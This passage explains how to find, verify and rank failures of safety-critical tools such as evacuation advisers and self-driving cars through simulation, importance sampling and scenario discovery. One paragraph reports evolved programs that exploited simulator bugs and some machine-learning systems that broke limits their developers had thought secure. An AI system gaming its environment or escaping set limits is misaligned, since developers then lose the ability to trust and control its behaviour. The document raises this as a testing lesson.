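Simulator errors are a bigger problem for search than for random testing. Let $m(x)$ be the true failure margin of a scenario and $e(x)$ the simulator's error. The tester sees only

$$\hat{m}(x) = m(x) + e(x).$$

Random testing picks scenarios without regard to the simulator's error, but a search looks for the scenario with the lowest $\hat{m}(x)$. That value may be low because the scenario is dangerous or because the simulator overstates the danger.

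Suppose a tool's advice always gets everyone out with an hour to spare, and the simulator's errors in that margin follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. About one random run in 740 will then show a false failure. If the errors are independent, a search that finds the lowest margin among 1,000 scenarios has about a 74 per cent chance of reporting a false failure.

Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that it can occur even when a model is highly accurate on the data used to build it. Search also tends towards extreme conditions, where little data is available to correct the simulator.

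*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects many examples from programs that evolve solutions in simulators. In one, simulated creatures had to learn to move. The simulator calculated motion by a simple method whose errors built up at high speeds, and some creatures exploited this by rapidly twitching small body parts. After the researchers fixed the bug, the creatures evolved ways of moving that obeyed physics. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 accounts from machine learning, including some of programs that broke limits their developers had thought secure. A tester should therefore expect some early failures to come from simulator bugs, fix those bugs and search again.

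### Replaying failures in a better simulator

One way to detect simulator errors is to search for failures in a fast, simple simulator and then rerun them in a slower, more faithful one. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 driving scenarios in both kinds. The simulators gave the same result in 78.5 per cent of scenarios for one driving program and 62.3 per cent for another, mostly because the car was safe in both. Only 1.7 per cent of scenarios produced a failure in both simulators.

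One comparison gave searches equal time budgets. Searching only in the fast simulator produced about 8 failures per search that also occurred in the faithful one, while searching only in the faithful simulator produced about 74, with half as many tests. Where the simulators disagreed, the fast one had usually missed a failure. Rerunning the fast simulator's failures in the faithful one removes false alarms but doesn't find the failures it missed.

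Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a program to predict where the two simulators would agree, and used the low-fidelity one only in those cases. This raised the average to 156 confirmed failures. But when they took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one, 20 per cent failed in one set of tests and 16 per cent in another.

An exact replay can also reject a real weakness because the timing is slightly off. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer (2021), in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*, dealt with this by adapting each failure to the faithful simulator with a method called the backward algorithm:

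1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until it finds a failure.
2. Start the faithful simulator ten steps before the end of that failing run, and train a neural network to choose disturbances that cause a failure from there.
3. After a success, move the starting point four steps earlier and train again, until the run starts at the beginning.
4. If training reaches a set limit without a failure, move back anyway. After five such moves in a row, reject the original failure as false.

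Each stage is fairly easy because the network has already learned to cause a failure from the later steps. Random variation in training lets the new failure differ from the old one. Many false failures should also take little compute to reject, because the first runs are short.

Koren and colleagues tested the method on a car approaching a pedestrian at a crosswalk. They compared it with adaptive stress testing run only in the faithful simulator.

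| Simplification in the cheap simulator | Faithful steps, direct search | Faithful steps, backward algorithm | Share of direct search | Extra cheap steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer time steps | 44,800 | 19,760 | 44.1% | 25,600 |
| Values rounded to one decimal place | 46,800 | 13,320 | 28.5% | 57,200 |
| No smoothing of noisy measurements | 44,800 | 18,600 | 41.5% | 112,000 |
| No simulated laser sensor | 135,000 | 6,330 | 4.7% | 100,000 |

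Reusing the network trained in the faster simulator cut the first three shares to 34.0, 6.1 and 6.1 per cent. But in some other trials, a new network found a failure and the reused one did not. Koren and colleagues recommend trying the reused network first and training a new one if it finds no failure.

The time saved depends on how much faster the fast simulator is than the faithful one. In the third case, the method with a new network saved 26,200 steps in the faithful simulator but used 112,000 in the fast one, so it saves time only if a faithful step takes more than about 4.3 times as long. In the tests by Sorokin and colleagues, the fast simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster. The method makes more sense when the faithful simulator is very slow. In a trial on DriveSim, an industrial simulator from Nvidia, the method found a failure in 4,060 steps, which still took ten hours.

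The method found a failure in all five trials, so the trials show that it saves computation but not how reliably it rejects false failures. Koren and colleagues also warn that starting from the low-fidelity simulator's failures may steer the search away from failures that appear only in the high-fidelity one.

If neither simulator is clearly better, a tester can search in both at once. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested lane-keeping software in three simulators. When the search used one simulator, an average of 47 per cent of the failures were reproduced in the others. When it used two and favoured roads on which they gave similar results, the share rose to 70 per cent. Agreement is weaker evidence if the simulators share a flaw. For example, two fire models that use the same equations for how fast flames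 spread will agree even where those equations are wrong.

Driving researchers can also test a simulated failure in the real world. For *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a team repeated seven simulated tests on a track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Two of the tests had failed in simulation, and the car behaved unsafely in five of their eight track runs, hitting the dummy once. The other five had been safe in simulation, but one of their 15 track runs was a very near miss. In repeated runs of one test, the gap between the car and the dummy ranged from 3 to 14 metres, so a single run would have been weak evidence.

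Researchers can't stage a real disaster to test an evacuation adviser, so the closest substitute is to find the past disaster most similar to the scenario in which the adviser failed and check whether the simulator reproduces what happened. If the failure depends on traffic stopping in thick smoke, for example, the simulator should first reproduce a real evacuation through smoke.

### Building scenarios from records

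Records can also supply the scenarios themselves, which makes impossible ones less likely. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started with 2,295 crash reports that companies had filed with the US road safety regulator. They removed reports with redacted descriptions or with movements their simulator could not easily reproduce, such as reversing, which left 235. They sorted these into 20 groups by road type, the movements of the two vehicles, whether there were roadworks, and the written description. A language model then rewrote one description from each group and turned it into a simulator scenario. If there was no crash, the model adjusted the scenario to bring the vehicles closer together.

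Of the 20 scenarios, 17 matched the road type, movements and roadworks of their group. In the scenarios, the tested car often hit traffic cones at roadworks. Only nine of the 235 crashes involved roadworks, and a standard test that varies only the vehicles' speeds would leave out roadworks.

The scenarios are only loosely tied to real crashes. The language model changed events that the simulator could not represent, and when one group's records contained no useful description of a crash, it generated a fictional one. The adjustments also changed speeds and distances without reference to the original report. The records are therefore evidence that this general type of situation occurs, but not that the exact scenario could. Discarding nine-tenths of the reports may also have removed many of the strangest crashes.

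After-action reports, which agencies write to review their response to a disaster, could play a similar role for emergency tools by showing which breakdowns occurred together, in what order and how far apart. The 2008 fire near Paradise, for example, shows that one fire can close three of a town's four southern exits. A tester could also take the order of events from a report and let the search vary only the timing and severity.

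Major disasters are far rarer than car crashes, however, and a report can include only what somebody noticed. Even detailed records may fit many versions of events, as with the power line failures that researchers reconstructed from customer outages. A matching record is good evidence that a combination can happen, but the lack of one is weak evidence that it can't.

### Asking experts

Experts can help at two points: they can guide the search or judge its results. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, used them for guidance. People labelled moments from simulated motorway driving as dangerous or safe, and a neural network learned to imitate them. At each step before a crash, the search received the reward

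$$(1-\sigma^2)\,\beta\mu + \sigma^2 h,$$

where $\mu$ is the network's average estimate of danger, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its estimates, $\beta$ sets the weight of the human labels, and $h$ is a simple measure based on the distance to the car ahead. When the network is unsure, the reward relies more on $h$. In one set-up, the median share of unsafe moments in the crashes rose from 21 to 32 per cent.

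These labels record whether a situation is dangerous, not whether it could happen. The reward also replaces the usual probability term, so the search isn't rewarded for likely behaviour. A tester could instead ask people to label scenarios as possible or impossible, but the search would then exploit the network's mistakes just as it exploits a simulator's. Experts would still need to check the final failures.

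Reviewing hundreds of failures one by one is slow. *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures* (2023) presents a method that learns rules describing groups of failures, so that people can check each rule against what they know about the system. For example, an expert who judges that the wind can't reverse within a minute could reject all the failures that depend on such a reversal at once.

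A Dutch flood study, *Storylines of the impacts in the Netherlands* (de Bruijn, Van den Hurk and colleagues, 2023), is a better model for judging whether an extreme event is possible. The storm behind the July 2021 floods dropped more than 150 mm of rain in two days over 6,000 square kilometres. In a three-day session with specialists in water modelling and management, de Bruijn and colleagues hypothetically moved the same rainfall 100 to 350 km to other parts of the Netherlands.

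They then considered whether the rain could fall there. The hills that had helped lift the moist air would be missing, but hot, dry ground could also make air rise. High-pressure areas could hold the storm in place without the hills, and the North Sea could supply moisture if less came from the Baltic. Similar amounts of summer rain had fallen in nearby river basins under different weather patterns. This is a strong argument that each missing ingredient has a substitute, but a weaker argument that all the substitutes would occur together.

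The effects of the rain were less certain. In one region, the model simulated water levels in a canal up to 40 cm above the highest alert level for at least five days. But the model had never been calibrated for so much water and could not simulate water spilling over the banks. The rainfall may be possible even if the simulated flood is wrong, so experts should judge the two separately.

### How well people agree on realism

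Several driving studies have measured how closely raters agree on the realism of generated scenarios. For *From Particles to Perils* (2026), 30 experienced drivers rated the movements of surrounding vehicles in 12 videos of failures found by search. The median rating was above neutral for every video, and agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For *CoLT-Drive* (2026), agreement among five raters of edited road scenes was 0.78 for visual realism and 0.82 for physical plausibility on a similar scale. *Text2Scenario* (2025) reports agreement of 0.76, on a different measure, about whether the driving in 23 scenarios made sense, and attributes some of the disagreement to the raters' different driving experience.

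This is fairly good agreement, but people who agree can still be wrong. According to *How does Simulation-based Testing for Self-driving Cars match Human Perception?* (2024), realism ratings depend partly on the scenery, the design of the car and the size of objects. One driver in the video study wrote "I don't think this would happen in the real world" about a clip that apparently showed two cars colliding as they changed lanes at the same time, a mistake real drivers do sometimes make.

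A tester can measure this kind of error by mixing real events in with the generated ones without telling the raters. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) did so with recorded movements of real people. Its raters also agreed well, but only after the researchers excluded seven of them for inattention or systematic bias. The check matters more for disasters, because few emergency managers have seen even one firestorm, while most drivers have seen thousands of lane changes. The tester could include disguised accounts of strange disasters that really happened. If emergency managers call a third of those impossible, their ratings of the generated scenarios should carry little weight.

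### Events without precedent

A serious objection to plausibility checks is that they may discard the events that testing is supposed to reveal. Paradise's fire chief considered the 2018 firestorm unrealistic to plan for, and at many weather stations the rain of July 2021 was heavier than any previously recorded. A check that required a precedent would have rejected both. Even if a panel wrongly rejects only a tenth of the possible failures, they will probably include the least familiar ones.

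An event can be unprecedented and still obey known physics. De Bruijn and colleagues defend their storylines by explaining how the rain could form, without estimating how probable it is. An expert who rejects a scenario should likewise have to name what makes it impossible, such as more rain than the air could supply or a car on a road that doesn't exist. Never having seen such an event is not enough reason to reject it. If nobody can either explain how the event would happen or say what rules it out, the tester can keep it on a separate list.

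This works much better for weather than for people. No law of physics prevents every household from ignoring a warning, or a dispatcher from sending all the crews to the wrong town. For human behaviour, testers have to rely on records and judgement, which are both biased towards familiar behaviour.

Sometimes the tester can make a scenario milder instead of arguing about whether it could happen. Suppose an adviser fails in a 130 km/h wind, and experts can't agree whether such a wind is possible in that valley. The tester can lower the wind speed step by step towards the 84 km/h gusts recorded near Paradise before the Camp Fire. If the adviser still makes the same mistake, the agency has a reason to fix it even if the stronger wind is impossible.

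## Ranking failures by realism and choosing a short list

After searching for failures and checking their plausibility, an agency may still have hundreds that could happen and time to fix or rehearse only a few. The natural order is from most to least likely, where "likely" can mean either the probability density of one scenario or the total probability of a failure mode. These two measures can rank failures in opposite orders.

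For example, the invented evacuation tool fails in winds above 40 km/h when all roads are open and above 30 km/h when one road is closed. Suppose the real wind speed is normally distributed around the forecast of 30 km/h, with a standard deviation of 5 km/h, and a road closes in 5 per cent of fires whatever the wind.

### The same two failures under five rules

A search for the most likely failure compares single scenarios. In each mode, the densest failing scenario is the one with the weakest wind that still causes failure. If $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, the densities at those winds are

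$$\text{open, 40 km/h: } 0.95 \times \frac{\varphi(2)}{5} \approx 0.0103, \qquad \text{closed, 30 km/h: } 0.05 \times \frac{\varphi(0)}{5} \approx 0.0040.$$

The open-road failure has about 2.6 times the density, so the search would report it first. The probability of each mode adds up all the winds that cause it:

$$\text{open: } 0.95 \times P(Z > 2) \approx 0.95 \times 0.0228 \approx 2.2\%, \qquad \text{closed: } 0.05 \times 0.5 = 2.5\%.$$

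Here $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The closed-road mode is more probable because it covers half of all winds, while the open-road mode covers only a thin tail. An agency that wants to know which failure it will see more often should use the second comparison.

Mode probabilities depend on estimates that may be inaccurate. If roads close in 4 per cent of fires, the probability of the closed-road mode falls to 2.0 per cent and the order of the two modes reverses. The two modes are equally probable when the chance of closure is about 4.4 per cent, and their densities are equal when it is about 12 per cent. Between those values, ranking by probability and ranking by density give different orders. Past records may not be enough to determine the order. If a road closed in one of the last 20 fires, the best estimate is 5 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.1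 to 25 per cent.

The order also depends on how the tester groups the failures. If the 5 per cent covers two roads with a 2.5 per cent chance each, and the tester counts each road as its own mode, both modes drop to 1.25 per cent and rank below the open-road mode. Grouping failures by the repair that would fix them makes the order less arbitrary, because each repair then has one number.

Multiplying probability by harm accounts for how bad each failure is. In a wind of $w$ km/h, the number of vehicles that have not left when the fire arrives is $18{,}000 - 720{,}000/w$ with the roads open and $16{,}000 - 480{,}000/w$ with one closed. Averaged over the winds that cause failure, these numbers are about 780 and 1,770. Multiplying them by the mode probabilities gives 17 vehicles per fire for the open-road mode and 44 for the closed-road mode. This separates the modes much more clearly than their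 probabilities alone, which are 2.2 and 2.5 per cent. However, a 1 per cent chance of leaving 1,000 vehicles behind gives the same product as a 10 per cent chance of leaving 100, and many emergency managers would not consider the two equal.

Ranking failures by distance from recorded events requires no probabilities, but it requires a common scale for different kinds of change. Suppose the county has records of two fires, both with all roads open, in winds of 30 and 38 km/h. A failure at 41 km/h with the roads open is 3 km/h from the nearest record. A failure at 31 km/h with one road closed is 1 km/h and one closure away. The ranking depends on whether a closed road counts for more or less than 2 km/h of wind, which can't be determined from the records. The rule also ignores frequency, since a scenario close to one freak event gets the same score as a scenario equally close to fifty ordinary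 ones.

Experts can weigh such different things, and they may know that the road in question floods every winter, but they tend to favour familiar scenarios. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* argues that sets of planning scenarios tend to stay close to business as usual, or else mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily. A tester can at least check that an expert's ranking is coherent. For example, "a closed road and a wind above 40 km/h" should not rank as more likely than "a closed road".

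| Ranking rule | What it needs | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the single scenario | A disturbance model near the failing scenario | Changes with the choice of variables and favours untypical paths |
| Probability of the failure mode | A full disturbance model and a way to group failures | Changes with the grouping and omits modes the search missed |
| Probability times harm | The same, plus a measure of harm | Equates rare disasters with frequent small losses |
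| Distance from recorded events | Good records and a common scale | Puts unprecedented events last and ignores frequency |
| Expert order | People who know the area and the hazard | Favours familiar events |

### Why the densest failure can be untypical

Density is the easiest of the five to compute, and a search for the most likely failure produces it automatically, so its flaws are worth understanding in detail.

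One problem with ranking failures by probability density is that the result depends on which quantity the tester records. In the example, the wind speed $w$ and the fire's arrival time $t = 240/w$ carry the same information. Switching from wind speed to arrival time multiplies the density by $w^2/240$, which is 6.67 at 40 km/h but 3.75 at 30 km/h. This raises the open-road failure's density from 2.6 to 4.6 times that of the other failure. If the tester instead records wind power, which rises with the cube of wind speed, the ratio falls to 1.4. If the chance of closure were 10 per cent, the ratio would be 1.2 in wind speed and 0.7 in wind power, so the ranking would reverse. Changing the recorded quantity does not change the probability of either mode.

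The other problem appears when a scenario has many steps. Suppose the wind changes every six minutes for ten hours, which gives 100 independent disturbances, each measured in standard deviations from the forecast. The adviser fails if their average exceeds 0.3, which happens in about one run in 740. In the most likely failing path, the wind is 0.3 standard deviations too high at every step. This path has about $10^{22}$ times the density of a typical failing path, but wind is never that steady. In nearly all failing runs, the wind fluctuates by about one standard deviation around an average slightly above 0.3, because there are vastly more paths of this kind.

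This is a general property of distributions over many variables. *Bayesian inference* (2024) notes that the peak of such a distribution is likely to be very untypical of random draws from it.

An engineer can still learn from the smooth path that a slightly stronger wind is enough to cause a failure if it lasts all day. But if the real danger is gusts carrying embers across the road, a tester who studies only the smooth path will miss it.

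A search can avoid such paths by looking for failures among typical disturbances. Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, do this for models that generate video of what a robot or car might encounter next. The models start from random noise, in one case about a million numbers, and the search adjusts the noise until the video contains a chosen accident. Noise made of $D$ independent standard normal numbers almost always lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{D}$ from zero, although zero itself has the highest density. The search therefore pays a penalty of

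$$\left( \lVert \epsilon \rVert - \sqrt{D} \right)^2$$

for noise $\epsilon$ that is too close to zero or too far from it. Two more penalties discourage patterns that random noise would not contain. The method raised the share of high-impact outcomes detected from 54 to 94 per cent, though that figure reflects the whole method and not the penalties alone. A tester could apply the same penalty to a sequence of winds after converting it into independent numbers.

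A search for the most likely failure may find only unlikely ones. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck by adding errors to its estimate of the position of a vehicle cutting in ahead. Plain random sampling caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. After training, adaptive stress testing caused one in 94.6 per cent of 300 runs. The rate was 3.1 per cent for a diffusion model, a neural network trained here to generate varied failures. Yet the failures from adaptive stress testing were much less likely, with an average log-density of −2,870 against −1,491 for the diffusion model, and they resembled one another. The team had little computing time for tuning, and different settings moved the log-density by thousands, so a better-tuned search might have found more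 likely failures.

Warner and colleagues also offer a way to sort failures into modes before ranking them. Principal component analysis reduces each long sequence of errors to a few numbers that capture its main patterns, and a clustering program then groups similar sequences. The 300 runs they sampled from adaptive stress testing fell into three groups, and replaying an averaged sequence from a group reproduced the collisions. But grouping can't reveal a mode that the search never reached, and adaptive stress testing was the method that tended to repeat itself.

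### Estimating how often the tool fails

In the evacuation example, the two modes have a combined failure probability of 4.7 per cent. A real tool has no formula for this probability, so the tester has to estimate it from simulated runs. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), estimating a probability of about $10^{-r}$ to within 10 per cent by random sampling takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs. For a one-in-a-million failure, that is 100 million runs.

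Importance sampling, which Lipkis and Agogino used on their landing problem, can need far fewer. The tester draws $n$ scenarios from a distribution $q$, called the proposal, that favours danger, and estimates

$$\hat{P}(F) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \mathbf{1}[x_i \in F],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[x_i \in F]$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio $p/q$ is the weight of the run.

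For the evacuation tool, the tester could draw winds around 40 km/h instead of 30 and close a road in half the runs. About 74 per cent of runs would then fail, instead of 4.7 per cent. A failure at 35 km/h with a road closed has a weight of 0.1, because that wind is equally likely under the real and test distributions, but the closure is ten times as common in the test as in reality. A failure at 42 km/h with the roads open has a weight of about 0.12. The tester needs about 330 runs to estimate the failure rate with a typical error of 10 per cent, compared with about 2,050 using plain sampling. The advantage is much larger when failures are rarer.

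The proposal must be able to produce every kind of failure. If the tester leaves out road closures, the estimate will settle at 2.2 per cent, less than half the true figure, and more runs will only make it look more certain. *HOLMES* (2026) documents this kind of false convergence in estimates of how often manufactured circuits fail. With 756 variables, one established method stopped at an answer that was wrong by 99.9 per cent. With 864 variables, another met its stopping criterion with an error of 24.5 per cent. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) develops an estimator with error bounds that hold for a limited number of samples. Relying on such bounds is better than trusting an estimate because it has stopped changing, but they cannot account for failures that the proposal never draws.

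### Learning where the failures are

A good proposal requires some knowledge of where the tool fails, which is what the tester is trying to find out. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, learn both together. They fit a surrogate model that predicts, from the runs so far, how likely any scenario is to fail and how uncertain that prediction is. Each round adds three runs:

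1. a scenario that is fairly likely and whose outcome the surrogate is unsure about;
2. a scenario near the predicted border between safe and failing;
3. a scenario drawn from the region where the surrogate predicts failure, in proportion to its probability.

At the end, the program covers the range of scenarios with a fine grid and uses the surrogate in place of the simulator:

$$\hat{P}(F) = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\, \hat{g}(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)},$$

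where $\hat{g}(x_i)$ is 1 if the surrogate predicts failure at grid point $x_i$ and 0 otherwise.

The main test was on a neural network that locates runways in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The search varied the angle of approach and the distance, and a run failed if the network did not detect the runway. Out of 999 runs, 571 failed. The estimated failure probability settled at 0.58 per cent after just over 400 runs, so plain sampling would have produced about six failures in 999 runs.

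Nobody knows the network's true failure probability, so the evidence for accuracy comes from artificial problems. On one built to resemble the runway test, the estimate was off by 0.7 per cent, while four simpler ways of choosing the runs gave errors of 26 to 58 per cent with the same surrogate. On another, with two separate failing regions and only 90 runs, choosing only scenarios near the border gave an error of 94 per cent, because the search stayed in one region. Choosing only uncertain scenarios gave an error of 4.4 per cent, and using all three rules together gave 3.6 per cent, so most of the improvement came from exploring uncertain scenarios.

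This method would suit an evacuation adviser with two main parameters, such as wind speed and the hour at which a road closes. The grid had 500 values for each parameter, or 250,000 points. Six parameters at the same spacing would need more than $10^{16}$ points. Moss and colleagues also stress that the result depends largely on the disturbance model, which they chose rather than fitted to flight records.

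For a scenario that unfolds over many steps, the proposal can instead choose one disturbance at a time. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, train a neural network to pick a distribution for the next disturbance $x_t$ from the current state $s_t$ of the simulation. The weight of a complete run is the product

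$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Everything else about the run cancels, because the simulator and the tool behave the same way under both distributions. The method uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to collect runs that fail or nearly fail, then trains the network on them. In a test with a balanced pole, the network learned to push the pole further in the direction it was already leaning. In an evacuation, it might learn to delay buses once smoke has slowed the traffic.

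Delecki and colleagues tried it on four systems that fail between 2 and 7 times in 100,000 runs. The table shows the average error of the estimate after 50,000 runs. The version of the cross-entropy method in the middle column uses the same proposal in every state.

| System | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy method | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced pole | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 28% | 22% | 9% |
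| Aircraft collision avoidance | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 74% | 113% | 9% |

The pole can fall to the left or the right. The cross-entropy method pushed it only one way and never sampled falls in the other direction, and its estimates averaged 54 per cent too low. This is the same problem as the forgotten road closure, but in a published experiment. The reference values came from ten million plain runs, which would include only about 200 pole failures, so they are uncertain by about 7 per cent. An error of 6 per cent is within that uncertainty.

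Long runs remain difficult because the weights multiply. A ratio of only 1.05 at each of 200 steps gives a weight of about 17,000, and a few such runs can dominate the estimate. Practitioners have met a related problem with other methods. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of driving tests that consulted people in the industry, discusses subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into stages. If a tenth of fires leave the town less than two hours to spare, a tenth of those leave less than one hour, and a tenth of those leave none, the failure probability is one in 1,000. Practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but saw scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation.

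### Choosing a few failures for an exercise

An emergency manager planning an exercise needs perhaps five scenarios, but the top five in any ranking may be almost the same. Suppose there is room for two of these three failures: a fire with a closed road and a 36 km/h wind, which leaves about 2,670 vehicles behind; one with a closed road and a 37 km/h wind, which leaves about 3,030; and one with open roads and a 43 km/h wind, which leaves about 1,260. Ranking by harm picks both closed-road fires, so the staff would rehearse one problem twice.

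Girshfeld, Hulse and Irshad, in *Uncovering Hazards Using Multi-Objective Optimization to Explore the Faulty State-Space*, score the list as a whole. For a list $R$ of $n$ failures, where $C(h_i)$ is the severity of failure $h_i$ and the vector $z_i$ describes it, two totals matter:

$$f_1(R) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} C(h_i), \qquad f_2(R) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \min_{i \neq j} \lVert z_j - z_i \rVert.$$

The second measures difference by adding up each failure's distance from its nearest neighbour, so a near copy contributes almost nothing. The search maximises a weighted sum of the two, scaled to comparable sizes, with weight $w$ on severity and $1-w$ on difference. It evolves a separate population of candidates for each place on the list, then tries combinations of candidates. It can reuse each candidate's simulation result in every combination, which saves many runs.

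They tested it at NASA on a simulated rover that follows a line around a corner. The search altered friction, drift and the transfer of power in the drive system as the rover entered the turn, and severity was how far the rover strayed from the line. When $z$ described the faults, a weight of zero on severity gave a widely spread list in which most faults did little harm, while a high weight made all the faults converge on a single point. Of the five weights tried, 0.5 gave the best balance, but even that list was largely a cluster of similar bad outcomes, with one exception.

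When $z$ instead described where the rover ended up, weights of 0.25 and 0.5 produced many different endings that were also severe. The faults behind those endings were fairly varied too, whereas varied faults often led to the same ending. For a response exercise, it therefore seems better to choose scenarios that differ in outcome, such as a blocked exit, a late warning or a full shelter. Differences in cause are more useful to engineers who want to add warnings or operating limits.

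The results depended heavily on the weights, and finding good weights requires running the search several times. An earlier exhaustive search of the same rover model took less total computing time, although it could miss severe faults between its grid points. The rover tests also did not include probability. An emergency manager could replace $C$ with probability times harm, or first remove failures below some minimum probability.

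Planners who write scenarios for other purposes have the same problem. Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario search*, use optimisation to find sets of scenarios that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive. They compared it with three older approaches (scenario matrices, generic archetypes and clustering) on Schelling's segregation model, a simple simulation in which households move if too few of their neighbours are like them. Their sets scored better on all three qualities, partly because only their method optimised for them. The result may also not carry over to wildfires, which are much harder to simulate. *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning* (2021) describes a method that filters an exponentially large number of combinations down to a small, varied set. Its developers used it to produce scenarios for Finland's National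 Emergency Supply Organization.

### Describing failures by simple rules

A tester can describe all the failures at once instead of choosing examples. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a method for this, called scenario discovery, in the early 2000s. The tester runs a simulator across a wide range of conditions, marks the runs with the outcome of interest, and looks for simple rules that separate them from the rest. For the evacuation tool, good rules would be "wind above 40 km/h" and "a road closed and wind above 30 km/h".

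Testers measure a rule by its coverage and purity. Coverage is the share of all failures that satisfy the rule, and purity is the share of scenarios satisfying the rule that fail. Researchers call purity "density", but "purity" is clearer because the measure is unrelated to probability density. Testers usually count a rule's conditions or regions to judge how easy it is to understand, but there is no agreed measure.

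The most common algorithm, the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), starts with a box around all the runs. It repeatedly shaves off the thin slice whose removal most improves the purity, and the analyst chooses where to stop. A decision tree (CART) instead repeatedly splits the runs in two. *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) compares these two with HHCART(D), a newer tree that can also split along sloping lines, using 10,000 points around artificial shapes with blurred edges.

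| Shape | Method | Regions | Coverage | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted rectangle | PRIM | 1 | 79% | 80% |
| Tilted rectangle | CART | 3 | 70% | 86% |
| Tilted rectangle | HHCART(D) | 2 | 80% | 84% |
| Barbell | PRIM | 2 | 68% | 93% |
| Barbell | CART | 4 | 77% | 90% |
| Barbell | HHCART(D) | 1 | 88% | 79% |

The sloping tree gained little, and its rules are far harder to explain. Its single region for the barbell needed four conditions, each on a weighted sum of the variables. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the method of choice, but PRIM's boxes will often fit only roughly. In the evacuation example, if the clearing time $c$ can vary, the border of failure is the curve $240/w = 2 + c$, which a box cannot match exactly.

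Coverage also depends on how the tester sampled. If the runs spread the wind evenly from 20 to 60 km/h and close a road half the time, the rule "wind above 40 km/h" covers 80 per cent of the failures. Under the disturbance model, it accounts for only 49 per cent of the failure probability. The other 51 per cent comes from closed roads in winds between 30 and 40 km/h, which an analyst might have dismissed as minor. When a disturbance model exists, weighting each run by $p/q$, as in importance sampling, corrects the coverage figure.

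### Ranking without credible probabilities

Often no such model exists, or the people involved dispute it. Analysts developed scenario discovery for that situation. A tester can ask experts whether the chance of a road closure is above or below 4.4 per cent, the point at which the two modes swap ranks, instead of asking for the exact chance. Experts may agree on the answer even if they disagree about the exact chance.

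A range can also be enough for a decision. If the chance of closure is between 1 and 10 per cent, the total failure probability is between 2.8 and 7.0 per cent. A regulator who would reject any tool that fails in more than 2 per cent of fires can reject this one without a better estimate, provided everyone accepts the wind model.

For a ranking, the tester can calculate the order under several disturbance models and see what survives:

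| Disturbance model | Open-road mode: probability | Closed-road mode: probability | Open-road mode: vehicles left per fire | Closed-road mode: vehicles left per fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.2% | 2.5% | 17 | 44 |
| Roads close in 3% of fires | 2.2% | 1.5% | 17 | 27 |
| Roads close in 10% of fires | 2.0% | 5.0% | 16 | 89 |
| Roads close in 2% of fires below 30 km/h and 8% above | 2.1% | 4.0% | 16 | 71 |
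| Standard deviation of wind is 7 km/h | 7.3% | 2.5% | 91 | 58 |

The order changes twice when the failures are ranked by probability alone. When they are ranked by expected harm, the closed road comes first in every version except the last, and the order reverses only at a wind standard deviation somewhere between 6 and 7 km/h. The agency would therefore learn little about this ranking from a better count of road closures, which are rare and hard to study. It should instead check the size of its wind forecast errors by comparing years of archived forecasts with measurements. The fourth row has the same overall closure rate as the first, but linking closures to strong winds raises the closed-road mode from 2.5 to 4.0 per cent.

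Some failures can be ranked without estimating their probabilities. If one failure needs a road closure and another needs the same closure plus a phone outage, the second cannot be more probable under any disturbance model. Rules from scenario discovery make such cases easy to spot. This method ranks only some pairs, and a tester should report the rest as ties instead of inventing a difference.

Warner and colleagues also avoid measuring real errors, but they do it by setting the disturbance model to the largest sensor errors that a safety requirement would allow, with larger errors at greater distances. They argue that any sensor meeting the requirement should be at least as safe as the modeled one. An agency could similarly test its adviser with the largest forecast errors that its weather supplier's guarantee allows. But their model draws a new error at each step, and a sensor with smaller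 errors that all point the same way for several seconds could cause more collisions. Such a requirement therefore has to limit how long errors last as well as their size.
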